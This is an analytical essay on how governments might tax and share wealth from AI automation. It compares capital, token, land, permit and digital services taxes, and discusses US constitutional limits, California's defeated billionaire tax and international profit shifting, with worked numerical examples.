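Norway is the standard counterexample to the claim that easy money must corrupt a state. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and an active press, when it found oil in the 1960s. It then put much of the income into a public fund. Drago and Laine accept Norway as proof that good institutions can help a country avoid the resource curse, but warn that few countries have institutions as good.

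Norwegians kept their jobs, however. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue, and the rest comes from other sources, including taxes on work and spending. The government's ministries, police and army also depend on Norwegians who could refuse to cooperate. Norway's experience therefore shows that a democracy can manage a large new source of wealth while citizens keep their leverage, but not that the same institutions would last if that leverage disappeared.

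### Fixing leverage in law before it fades

If citizens are going to lose leverage, they could use it while they still have it. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes before those governments lose their incentive to look after people. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports acting early. In their account, elites extended the vote to citizens during brief periods of danger, and citizens kept it afterwards.

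The public's leverage depends heavily on the order in which machines take over different jobs. If AI replaces most workers before it replaces soldiers and police, θ rises first, and ordinary people may have unusually strong leverage for a period. Drago and Laine expect office work to be automated before physical work because robotics lags behind software, which suggests such a period could occur. But surveillance can also be automated with software, and a government that did this early could remove the public's leverage before most people had lost their jobs and seen a reason to act.

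Past laws stayed in force partly because the groups that won them could strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve if someone tried to repeal them. A constitutional right to a basic income might lack comparable protection. A majority could still vote to defend it, but a government that no longer feared the majority could suspend the right in an emergency or let inflation erode the payment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) looks for something to replace the strike and give citizens similar leverage. A share of computing power, like the one Altman has suggested, would do this only if the machines stopped when citizens withheld their shares and the machines' owner couldn't override this. Non-voting shares and unconditional payments give citizens nothing to withhold.

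Laws could also preserve the power to refuse orders. A legislature could require human consent for arrests and the use of force, divide control of automated weapons among several bodies, and make government AI systems obey court rulings as well as ministers. These rules would make government somewhat less efficient, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push governments to drop them. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A law passed early can give citizens more time and better legal claims, but for it to last after their labour has lost its value, they also need some control over the machines that enforce it.

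## Which kind of income will grow, and which levy reaches it

A government able and willing to redistribute still has to decide what to tax, and who receives the income may change. A tax on AI services could raise plenty this decade and very little in the next if the gains shift to data centre owners, landowners or nurses. Much of the disagreement over token taxes, capital taxes and shared ownership comes from different guesses about who will end up with the money.

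### Following the scarce input

In the model of Growiec and colleagues, production takes two things, physical capital and thinking. Physical capital covers buildings, tools, robots and the computers that run AI. Thinking comes from people or from AI software. In symbols,

Y = F(K, S), with S = G(H, AI),

where Y is output, K is physical capital, S is all the thinking, H is the part that people do and AI is the part that software does. Capital and thinking complement each other, as a truck and a driver do.

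When two inputs complement each other strongly, the scarcer one gets most of the income. A simple version of their formula, with weights chosen for easy arithmetic, is

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/S).

Suppose that AI makes thinking nine times as plentiful while the amount of hardware stays the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 100 | 100 |
| Thinking | 100 | 900 |
| Output | 100 | 180 |
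| Income of hardware owners | 50 | 162 |
| Income of those who supply thinking | 50 | 18 |

Output rises by 80 percent, but the suppliers of thinking earn about a third of what they did before, because an extra unit of thinking now adds very little without more machines to direct.

Growiec and colleagues apply this logic to three possible futures. If AI remains a tool, human thinking stays scarce while software gets better and cheaper. AI software's share of income rises for a while and then falls towards zero, and workers and hardware owners split the rest in a stable ratio. If AI can do some essential tasks on its own but not others, people move to the remaining tasks. Output rises much more and the temporary rise in AI's share may last longer, but the long-run split looks the same.

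Under full automation, human thinking is no longer essential. A company can copy a finished model onto another server for almost nothing, but someone still has to build the server. Hardware therefore limits output, and its share of income approaches 100 percent. AI software's share could rise sharply at first, until AI has taken over the existing machines it can operate. So in all three futures, the software eventually earns almost nothing.

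The result for full automation holds only if thinking keeps outgrowing hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow equally fast in the long run, which would keep hardware's share steady below 100 percent. Copied models also need servers to run on, so useful thinking can outgrow hardware only if the software keeps becoming more efficient. The broader point still holds, because competition would push down the price of something that costs nothing to copy. Railways are a partial precedent. Trammell notes that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods they carried, and much less to railway owners and engineers.

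### Which levies keep working

Growiec and colleagues then ask which policies reach the income that grows. Their comparison assumes that the state pays out any revenue in equal amounts:

| Policy | Income inequality under full automation | Inequality of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Falls | Unchanged |
| Auctioned permits for computers and robots | Falls | Unchanged |
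| Land or energy tax | Falls, but less reliably | Unchanged |
| Consumption tax | Falls, but by less | Unchanged |
| Token tax | No lasting effect | Unchanged |

The token tax, a tax on AI services, could at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax would, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. It becomes less effective over time because the income it taxes declines.

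A capital tax keeps its base. Suppose that all income comes from capital and that the Gini coefficient for income is 0.75, Trammell's figure for US wealth. The state takes half of everyone's capital income and pays it back equally. The mean stays the same and every gap between two people halves, so the Gini coefficient falls to 0.375. In general, with a tax rate of τ,

new Gini = (1 − τ) × old Gini.

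A 44 percent tax would be enough to keep the coefficient at 0.42, the current US figure for income before redistribution. If more concentrated ownership raised the pre-tax coefficient to 0.95, Trammell's illustrative figure, the tax would have to be 56 percent.

None of this changes who owns capital. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households would still hold 54 percent of household-owned public stock and the votes that come with it. If the state instead put half of all capital into equal accounts that nobody could sell, the Gini coefficients for income and ownership would both fall to 0.375, and the top 1 percent's share of stock would fall from 54 to 27.5 percent.

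A 100 percent capital tax and equal ownership of everything would both give people identical incomes. Growiec and colleagues expect equal ownership to be more durable. Under the tax, a small group would still own the machines and have a strong incentive to hide income, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments.

The payments also have to keep up with the economy. If output grew by 10 percent a year, a basic income of $1,000 a month that rose only with inflation would shrink from about a tenth of American output to about 1.5 percent after twenty years. A legislature could prevent this by tying the payment to total capital income. Equal capital holdings would grow with the capital stock without such a rule.

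### Land, energy and permits

Owners can stop building robots or build them in another country, but they can't reduce the supply of land or move it. A land tax therefore avoids the main drawbacks of a capital tax, but its base is small. Trammell puts natural resources' share of world income at around 5 percent, and a tax can't take more than that, because nobody would want to own an acre that rents for $50 a year and is taxed $60. If the American share were also 5 percent, taxing all of it away would cover only about half the cost of the $1,000 basic income. Urban land would add to the base, but much of its value comes from being near other people, which may matter less once machines do the work.

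Land could become much more important later. Hardware is the scarce input in the Growiec model, but robots that build robots might eventually make it plentiful. Energy, minerals and sites for the machines would then be the scarce inputs. Trammell expects natural resources' share of income to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, though that may take a very long time. Growiec and colleagues leave land and energy out of their formal model and rank taxes on them by analogy with the capital tax, so this part of the ranking is the least secure.

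An energy tax is easier to administer than a robot tax because it can use existing electricity meters, while a robot tax needs a legal definition of a robot. But owners can respond by making their chips more efficient, which reduces electricity use and therefore revenue.

The state could charge for robots and AI computers before they exist by selling permits to build them. Growiec and colleagues quote a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues called "Plan A", in which countries agree to cap their total production of these machines. Governments auction the permits, companies can trade them, and everyone receives a "Citizen's Dividend" from the proceeds. Suppose a robot earns $30,000 a year, and investors would build it if it earned only $20,000 a year, which includes a normal return. Bidders would pay up to $10,000 a year for the permit, so the auction would collect the rent and leave investors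 their normal return.

Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax with equal payments, but harder to evade because the owner pays before building. However, a permit has value only while the cap keeps robots scarce. If governments raised the cap until a robot earned just $20,000, the permit price would fall to zero and the dividend would disappear, whereas a capital tax would still raise money. People who relied on the dividend would have a reason to vote for fewer robots, even if more robots would make most goods cheaper.

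### Monopoly rents and other gaps in the ranking

Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output. An AI company with a lasting monopoly could earn much more than that. Suppose such a company charges customers $10 billion a year. It spends $7 billion on servers, electricity and staff, and the other $3 billion is payment for the model itself. Good competitors would shrink that $3 billion towards nothing, but without them it could last for decades, and a tax on AI services would keep raising money from it.

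The rent would last if the best models tend towards natural monopoly, as Vipra and Korinek think, but not if laggards can catch up cheaply, as Goldstein and Salib expect. If it does last, a tax on profits would target it better than a token tax, which can raise the price customers pay. Korinek and Lockwood likewise think it is efficient to tax a chipmaker's monopoly rent, but not the ownership of chips.

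Revenue from actual token taxes would also fall more slowly than in the model by Growiec and colleagues, where the tax applies only to the income of AI software. Most proposals would tax the customer's whole bill, which also pays for hardware. A 3 percent tax on the $10 billion bill raises $300 million. If competition eliminated the payment for software, the bill would fall to $7 billion and the tax would still raise $210 million. It would then in effect be a tax on hardware, but it would miss companies that run AI on their own machines. If the law also exempted business use, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, the tax would cover only what households buy directly.

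A basic income by itself reduces inequality relative to the mean, which is what Growiec and colleagues set out to measure. They write that it is neutral for inequality because adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the variance unchanged, but that is true only of the variance in dollars. If two people with incomes of $20,000 and $80,000 each receive $12,000, the gap between them is still $60,000, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.24. They concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient will be "slightly affected", but in this example it falls by a fifth, and a larger payment would reduce it further.

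The mistake matters little for policy because a government has to get the money from somewhere. If it funded the $12,000 by charging everyone the same amount, nothing would change. Growiec and colleagues are right that the effect of a basic income depends mainly on who pays for it.

### Taxing capital when saving drives growth

Trammell and co-author Dwarkesh Patel reach the strongest conclusion in this debate, arguing that under full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Trammell grants that a flat consumption tax with equal payments, which Korinek and Lockwood would rely on first, would be more efficient. But it would only slow the concentration of ownership, which would eventually become complete. The rich could avoid a progressive consumption tax by delaying their spending if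 they expect a future government to cut the tax.

Taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today. Growth in rich countries now depends mainly on better technology, but in a fully automated economy it would depend on how much owners reinvest. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year, owners reinvest everything they keep, and recipients of the tax revenue spend it. Without a tax, the economy grows 20 percent a year. With a 50 percent tax, it grows 10 percent, and after twenty years it is less than a fifth of the size it would have been without the tax. A 10 percent tax pays recipients much less at first, but from about the twenty-third year it pays them more than the 50 percent tax.

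Trammell accepts this drawback to spread power as well as income. Large inheritances look like the least harmful place to start. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living does. Trammell also considers requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, so that heavy savers' fortunes can't outgrow everyone else's.

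Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. Labour's share of income could fall from 60 percent to 30 without reaching zero. For capital to outgrow labour forever, new machines would have to keep earning more than it costs to own them, however many already exist. AI makes this harder in one respect, because its hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If a machine loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, it has to earn 33 percent a year. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income. This argument is weakened, however, because old machines lose value when new ones are better or cheaper, so the same savings buy more computing power every year.

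Albrecht's objection to the tax itself is stronger. While workers still matter to production, a tax on capital can lower their pay. In a hypothetical workshop, the first machine adds $19 a day to output, the second adds $18, and each further machine adds $1 less than the one before. Savers will pay for a machine only if it brings them at least $5 a day after tax, and every machine rents for what the last one adds.

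| | No tax | 50 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 15 | 10 |
| Output per day | $180 | $145 |
| Owners' income after tax | $75 | $50 |
| Wages | $105 | $45 |
| Tax revenue, all paid to workers | $0 | $50 |
| Workers' total income | $105 | $95 |

A machine now has to earn $10 before tax, so savers pay for fewer machines. Workers lose $60 in wages and get back only $50, even though they receive all the tax revenue. A worldwide tax would not solve this problem, because people could still save less even if they couldn't avoid the tax by moving their savings abroad. The loss takes time to appear, since the fifteen machines already exist when the tax begins. But at 30 percent depreciation a year, half the value of the stock would be gone in two years if owners stopped replacing it.

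The example depends on savers refusing any lower return. If they would settle for $4, the owners would bear part of the tax. It also depends on people having wages worth protecting. Under full automation, each extra machine could add $20 without any worker. People who owned nothing would then have no wages to lose and would gain from almost any capital tax. Trammell's remedy therefore suits full automation much better than the decades before it, when taxes on rent and consumption would harm wages less.

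### If some work stays human

The Stanford economist Charles Jones doubts that the endpoint is close. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and if AI does three-quarters of a job's tasks, the remaining quarter can become more valuable. Uber drivers are worse off, because a self-driving car does everything they do. Jones calls the tasks that limit production "weak links" and argues that whoever can perform them will earn high returns.

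*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Yet capital's share of income rose only from 35 percent to 42 percent. Jones and Tonetti got the task estimates by asking ChatGPT to research them, an approach they call "heroic", so the exact task figures deserve little trust. Still, automation clearly spread widely without giving capital most of the income.

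They also calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks with unlimited productivity and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of output, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. They set σ at 0.3, which means not easily at all. Software makes up about 2 percent of output, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited thinking in place of all office-type work, about a third of output, would raise it by only about 19 percent.

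In the long run, capital's share of income depends on how many tasks still need people. If machines eventually do all tasks, capital's share rises to 100 percent and growth explodes. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks forever but never reaches zero, capital's share can stay near 37 percent. If people always have to do, say, 5 percent of tasks, capital's share falls to zero, because machines become so productive that their services cost almost nothing. Income then goes to people who do the remaining work, such as calming a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building.

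This last outcome contradicts Growiec and colleagues, who expect capital to keep a stable share when automation is incomplete. Physical capital remains scarce in their model, whereas Jones and Tonetti allow for machines to become plentiful too. A capital tax would then raise less and less revenue, for the same reason as a token tax, while wage taxes would work again. The history of computers partly supports Jones and Tonetti. Information technology has stayed below 5 percent of US value added, according to Jones, because prices fell as fast as use grew. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* also notes that households spend many times more on restaurant meals than on computers and software.

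Critics mostly dispute the timing. Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but approaches 10 percent by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Past data can't settle the disagreement because they come from machines that could never do most of a person's job.

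How much a levy must raise also depends on growth. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares workers' total pay after ten years with what it would have been without AI, assuming 2 percent growth and a steady 60 percent labour share. If labour's share fell to 22.9 percent but growth rose to 10 percent, a transfer of 5.3 percent of output would make up the loss. If growth stayed at 2 percent, the same fall in labour's share would require a transfer of about 37 percent. A government that wanted only to protect workers from loss could therefore manage with modest taxes in a boom. Making incomes more equal or limiting owners' power would take much more, because those aims depend on how much richer owners become relative to workers.

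### Data that would settle the dispute

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve, so better scores on AI tests won't settle the disagreement. Growth figures may not settle it soon either. When Jones and Tonetti project the historical pace forward, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything.

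The overall capital share is also too crude, since it lumps together model companies' profits, ordinary returns on servers and income from land. Separate figures would say much more:

| What to measure | Result to look for | Levy that it favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' profits after they pay for computing and research | Profits stay high even as competitors improve | A tax on those profits, or a token tax |
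| Income from chips, data centres and robots | It takes a growing share of output even as machines multiply | A capital tax or shared ownership |
| Pay in jobs where AI does most of the tasks | It rises, and labour's share of income recovers | Taxes on wages and spending |
| Income from land, energy and minerals | It rises well above 5 percent of the total | Land and resource taxes |

High profits can be temporary. A chipmaker may earn a lot for three years because factories take that long to build, and a tax designed for a permanent shortage would then discourage companies from building the factories that would end the shortage. Returns that stay high after competitors have had time to expand are evidence of a more lasting shortage.

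The earliest sign of full automation might come from the factories that make the machines. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One way is to add up the human work that goes into a new server or robot, including the work of every supplier back to the mine. If that total keeps falling towards zero while production grows, the shortage of workers that has protected wages is disappearing. If it levels off because technicians still have to install and repair the equipment, their work remains a bottleneck and their wages should be rising.

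## How far law and borders let a state reach AI wealth

A tax on the right kind of income can still fail if a court strikes it down or the income is reported in another country. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, so its main obstacle is its own constitution. Countries that buy AI from those companies have to tax owners who live elsewhere.

### What the US Constitution allows

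Congress can tax almost anything, but the Constitution requires it to apportion "direct" taxes among the states by population. Suppose two states have ten million people each, and residents of one own $500 billion of AI shares while residents of the other own $5 billion. A direct tax of $10 billion on those shares would have to raise $5 billion from each state, so the rate would be 1 percent in the first and 100 percent in the second. No Congress would pass such a tax, so a court that classifies a wealth tax as direct in practice blocks it.

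The courts have not fully settled which taxes are direct. A tax on land is direct, but an excise, a tax on an activity such as distilling whisky or doing business as a corporation, is not. In 1895 the Supreme Court decided that a tax on income from property was direct, but in 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment let Congress tax "incomes" without apportionment. In 1920 the Court added that a gain isn't income until the owner realises it, for example by selling the asset. Later decisions loosened that rule without overturning it.

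*Moore v. United States* (2024) left open whether Congress can tax wealth or unrealised gains. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13 percent of an Indian company that had never paid them a dividend, and they owed $14,729 under a 2017 law on their share of its past profits. The Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two, on the narrow ground that the company had realised the income and Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. Four of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions saying that Congress can't tax unrealised gains without apportionment.

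Much AI wealth is in unsold shares. A founder whose stake rises from $10 billion to $30 billion owes no income tax on the gain until they sell, and can live well by borrowing against the shares. The U.S. Supreme Court may be only one vote short of striking down a federal tax on that $20 billion. It is much less likely to strike down taxes on dividends, corporate profits and gains from sales. The same is true of inheritance taxes, which the Court has treated as excises since 1900.

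### A tax paid in shares

The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz have designed a tax that avoids the question of unrealised gains because it applies to the company, not to its owners' gains. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they propose that every company owning generative AI make a single payment to the public in newly issued shares. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write that the Sanders bill took up their framework. In their article, however, they don't envisage the public holding a controlling interest, while the bill would take half.

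The company could give the public shares that match its existing classes, a stake in a separate entity that holds its AI business, or a new kind of interest with terms such as board seats. Matching shares would give the public allies, since other holders of the same shares also want the company to pay dividends and protect the shares' value. A separate entity would keep the public out of unrelated businesses but make it easier for the company to move profits out of the public's reach. The professors would let the Treasury define an AI company and revise the definition as companies found ways around it. The tax could also cover a chipmaker that earned more than a set share of its revenue from AI companies.

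They suggest that the tax could count as an excise, which needs no apportionment. They have some precedent, since in 1911 the Court upheld a federal tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business in corporate form. But they concede in a footnote that the stock tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect. This is a serious weakness, because opponents would argue that a property tax is a direct tax whatever Congress calls it.

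Payment in shares is less of a problem. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* recounts that the Court considered shells "ordinary articles of commerce". Listed shares are surely easier to price than shells. However, the case concerned a state tax, and the apportionment rule binds only Congress.

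Shareholders would also claim that the government had taken their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. If they won, the Treasury would owe them the fair value of the shares, which would cancel the whole gain from the $7 trillion Sanders fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that shareholders would keep every share they own and that the new shares would only dilute their holdings. They add that courts have allowed special charges on particular property owners unless the charge is "palpably arbitrary".

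Courts are more likely to treat a charge as a taking when it falls on a few owners, demands a particular asset or serves a particular purpose. A tax on a small group of companies, payable only in their own shares to a dedicated fund, has each of these features to some degree. Congress could make the tax legally safer by setting it in dollars and letting companies pay in cash or shares. But a company that didn't want the public to have a say in how it is run would then pay cash, so the tax might raise money without giving the public any ownership.

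### California's billionaire tax

States don't have to apportion their taxes, but rich people can leave a state much more easily than the country. Proposition 40, on California's ballot in November 2026, would have charged billionaires a one-time 5 percent tax on most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies, according to *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (Kaplow, 2026). The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* quotes the measure as describing the tax as an excise on "the activity of sustaining excessive accumulations of wealth", which stretches the usual meaning of "excise". Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care and the rest to education and food assistance.

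California's one-time billionaire tax applied to people who lived in the state at the start of 2026, so they couldn't avoid it by moving away during the campaign. The final text was dated 24 November 2025, which gave them about five weeks to leave beforehand. The California Budget & Policy Center, in *Billionaire Tax Explained*, expected a court challenge to this rule and warned that departures could reduce income tax revenue in later years. For example, a resident with $10 billion who pays $50 million a year in state income tax would owe $500 million under the one-time tax, but if they then left for good, the state would lose the same amount in income tax over ten years.

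California voters rejected the wealth tax. Billionaires had spent $378 million against it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The health workers' union behind the tax plans to try again in 2028. Passing it will be harder then, because voters also approved Proposition 42, a counter-measure billionaires put on the ballot that creates a new obstacle to wealth taxes (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). The same voters approved a tax on high incomes, so they weren't against taxing the rich in general (LAist, 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*).

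The California tax never took effect, so it provides no evidence of how many people would have left after paying it. European evidence suggests that relatively few rich people move. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues estimated from Scandinavian records that each percentage point of annual wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 percent. Reported wealth can respond much more. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43 percent within six years, and only about a quarter of that came from people moving. Hiding money was easy because Swiss banks didn't report customers' holdings to the tax office, but shares in a large AI company are easier to trace.

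Federal taxes are harder to escape by moving than California's. Americans owe federal tax wherever they live, and rich people who give up their citizenship generally pay tax on their unrealised gains when they do.

### Where companies book their profits

Companies can move profits to another country without moving staff. Suppose British customers pay an American AI company $1 billion a year, and serving them costs $700 million. If the company books the $300 million profit in Britain, it owes 25 percent in tax, or $75 million. But suppose it places the rights to its model in a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and that subsidiary charges the company's British subsidiary $290 million a year for a licence. The profit booked in Britain then falls to $10 million, and the tax to $2.5 million. Tax officials can object that the fee is too high, but nobody else sells a licence for that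 model, so they have no market price to compare it with.

The global minimum tax reduces the reward for shifting profits. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* describes the tax, which sets a floor of 15 percent and is part of a plan negotiated through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It covers corporate groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue. If a group pays less than 15 percent in some country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and other countries can step in as a last resort. In the example, the tax on the shifted $290 million rises from zero to $43.5 million. The company still saves $29 million by shifting its profit, and Britain still gets only $2.5 million if the tax haven collects the top-up.

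The global minimum tax is weaker for groups with an American parent, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. In January 2026 the countries in the OECD talks agreed to exempt these groups from top-up taxes charged by other parent countries and from the last-resort tax, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. The American tax starts at 12.6 percent and averages a group's profits across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low ones in a haven. The haven may still charge its own top-up tax, but if it doesn't, Britain can't charge one instead.

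Countries have good reason to want a common minimum tax rate on corporate profits. Suppose two countries each tax $100 billion of profit at 30 percent, collecting $30 billion apiece. If one cuts its rate to 25 percent and attracts half of the other's profits, it collects $37.5 billion and the other only $15 billion. Once the other cuts its rate too, profits even out again and each collects $25 billion. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a higher minimum for the most profitable companies. It would have little effect on American AI companies unless the United States joined.

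A stock tax, paid in shares, lets the parent company's home country reach profit kept in tax havens, because a government that owns 10 percent of the parent owns 10 percent of its worldwide profit. American law makes it hard for an existing company to escape by moving its legal address abroad, though a start-up could incorporate elsewhere from the beginning. Britain, however, has no practical way to make a Delaware corporation issue shares to the British Treasury.

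### Taxing where the customers are

A company can move its patents more easily than its customers, so several countries charge digital services taxes on the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users. Since 2020, Britain has charged 2 percent on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. If Britain extended the tax to AI models, the company in the example would owe $20 million on its $1 billion of sales, eight times what it pays in corporate tax after shifting its profit.

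Taxing revenue is crude because it ignores costs. A competitor that also had $1 billion in British sales but spent $990 million to serve them would owe the same $20 million, which would turn its $10 million profit into a $10 million loss. Many AI companies make no profit, so the tax would add to their losses or raise their prices.

A contribution based on domestic sales could take costs into account. Suppose the American company has $20 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit worldwide. If 5 percent of the sales are in Britain, Britain would tax 5 percent of the profit, or $300 million, wherever the company had booked it. At 25 percent, Britain would get back its $75 million. California and many other American states already divide companies' profits this way. But tax treaties between countries usually let a government tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed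 base in that government's country. An OECD plan to reallocate part of the largest companies' profits to the countries where their customers live has not taken effect.

The United States treats digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. It has threatened tariffs over them, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries with such taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that Canada repealed its tax, India dropped a similar levy and Italy agreed to reform its own. A country may therefore decide against a digital services tax to avoid tariffs, even if it can legally collect one.

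### Countries that buy their AI

American plans for public ownership of AI would pay Americans, even though much of the money would come from customers in other countries. The Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* notes that such plans raise questions about inequality between countries. IFOW, a British research institute, says in *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) that Britain's position is riskier than America's and warns that time to act is running out.

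Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, built a simulation of this problem. It follows 2,000 households, companies, a government and a foreign owner for 600 periods, and checks that every payment by one is income for another. Robots work alongside people in routine jobs, and AI does so in office jobs. As both spread, the foreign owner charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value produced in office work, or about 13 percent of the country's output. Companies deduct the fee from their profits, so they pay no corporate tax on it. The foreign owner uses the money to buy the country's capital.

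| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, share of output | Government's net worth, in years of output | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 0.9 | 69 percent |
| 15 percent tax on robot income | 1.5 percent | 1.5 | 64 percent |
| 10 percent levy on AI value | 3.7 percent | 2.8 | 51 percent |
| 30 percent tax on the licence fee, paid out to citizens | 4.0 percent | 0.9 | 40 percent |
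| Robot tax and AI levy, with servers at home | 5.2 percent | 3.2 | 48 percent |

The robot tax does little because competition has already driven down the return on robots. Moving the servers abroad barely affects the AI levy, which applies to domestic sales. Changing where the company books the licence fee has a larger effect. When Wossnig let the owner shift more of the fee to other countries, revenue under a package of levies fell from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and foreign ownership rose from 34 to 48 percent.

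Wossnig recommends combining the AI levy with the robot tax, domestic servers, a wealth tax and strict rules against profit shifting, and putting the proceeds into a public fund. The government could instead pay the money to citizens immediately. In the simulation, this reduces inequality most, with a wealth Gini coefficient of 0.506 compared with 0.535 under the AI levy, but leaves the government with a much smaller fund. The table also shows lower foreign ownership when citizens receive the money, although Wossnig presents the fund as the way to return ownership to the country. The two cases use different taxes as well as different spending, so they don't isolate the effect of saving the revenue. They do show that a country can reduce foreign ownership either way, and has to choose whether households or the state will own more instead.

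The 69 percent figure depends on the foreign owner spending the whole fee on the country's assets. If the owner takes the fee entirely in goods, foreign ownership falls to zero, but the country invests less and its output is roughly a quarter lower. The fee, 13 percent of output, is itself an assumption. For Britain it would be about $500 billion a year, while OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2025 was a little over $13 billion. Wossnig also tests competition, which would shrink both the fee and foreign ownership but leave nothing to tax.

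The wealth tax looks much too effective in the model. A 1 percent annual rate shrinks reported wealth by less than 1 percent and sends another 2 percent abroad. The Swiss study, which Wossnig cites, found a response many times larger. The case for adding a wealth tax depends on the size of this response, though the ranking of levies on the licence fee does not. A 30 percent tax on the fee would need new treaties. Britain's treaty with the United States, for example, generally bars Britain from taxing royalties paid to American owners.

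### When one country raises corporate tax alone

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models the world as 17 regions that compete for investment. If automation speeds up tenfold, capital's share of US income rises from about 34 to 60 percent by 2060. US output in 2050 is more than 70 percent higher than it would be without the speed-up, but world output hardly changes. Companies automate first where labour is expensive, which draws investment away from countries where it is cheap. China doesn't adopt the newest technology until 2046. In more extreme cases, Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa lose so much capital that they temporarily can't pay for their planned welfare. A country can therefore lose part of its tax base to AI before it has adopted much of the technology.

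Benzell and Ye then simulate giving every American a basic income of $5,000 a year. If income tax or VAT pays for it, the bottom 76 percent of earners are considerably better off, but output in 2050 is 2 to 3 percent lower. If the United States pays for it by raising corporate tax alone, businesses leave, the tax base shrinks and every group ends up worse off. They note that international agreement would make the corporate tax more attractive, but they didn't simulate one, so their results are evidence against acting alone but don't show how much of the loss an agreement would prevent. They see a similar pattern for a savings scheme for young workers, where much of the extra American saving flows abroad and each country would gain more if the others did the same.

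The two simulations seem to disagree about whether one country can tax AI because they test different taxes. Benzell and Ye's corporate tax applies where companies produce, so companies can avoid it by producing elsewhere. Wossnig's AI levy applies where companies sell, so they can avoid it only by giving up customers or disguising the sale.

### What a country can do alone

| Levy | Who can run it alone | Main limit |
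|---|---|---|
| VAT, including on AI services from abroad | Any country | It reaches residents' spending, not foreign owners' savings |
| Land tax | Any country | The base is small |
| Tax on data centres' electricity | A country that has data centres | Companies can build the next ones elsewhere |
| Digital services tax on AI | A country whose customers are worth keeping | American retaliation |
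| Stock tax | The parent company's home country | In the United States, the courts |
| Wealth tax | The owners' home country | Hidden wealth and, in the United States, apportionment |
| Much higher corporate tax | Nobody, if profits can move freely | It needs a common floor |
| Tax on licence fees | Few countries | It often needs new treaties |

Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. They warn that such taxes encourage companies to shop around for cheaper locations. The tax works well on existing data centres because they can't move. But a state that relied on it would have to keep attracting new ones, since the chips inside wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

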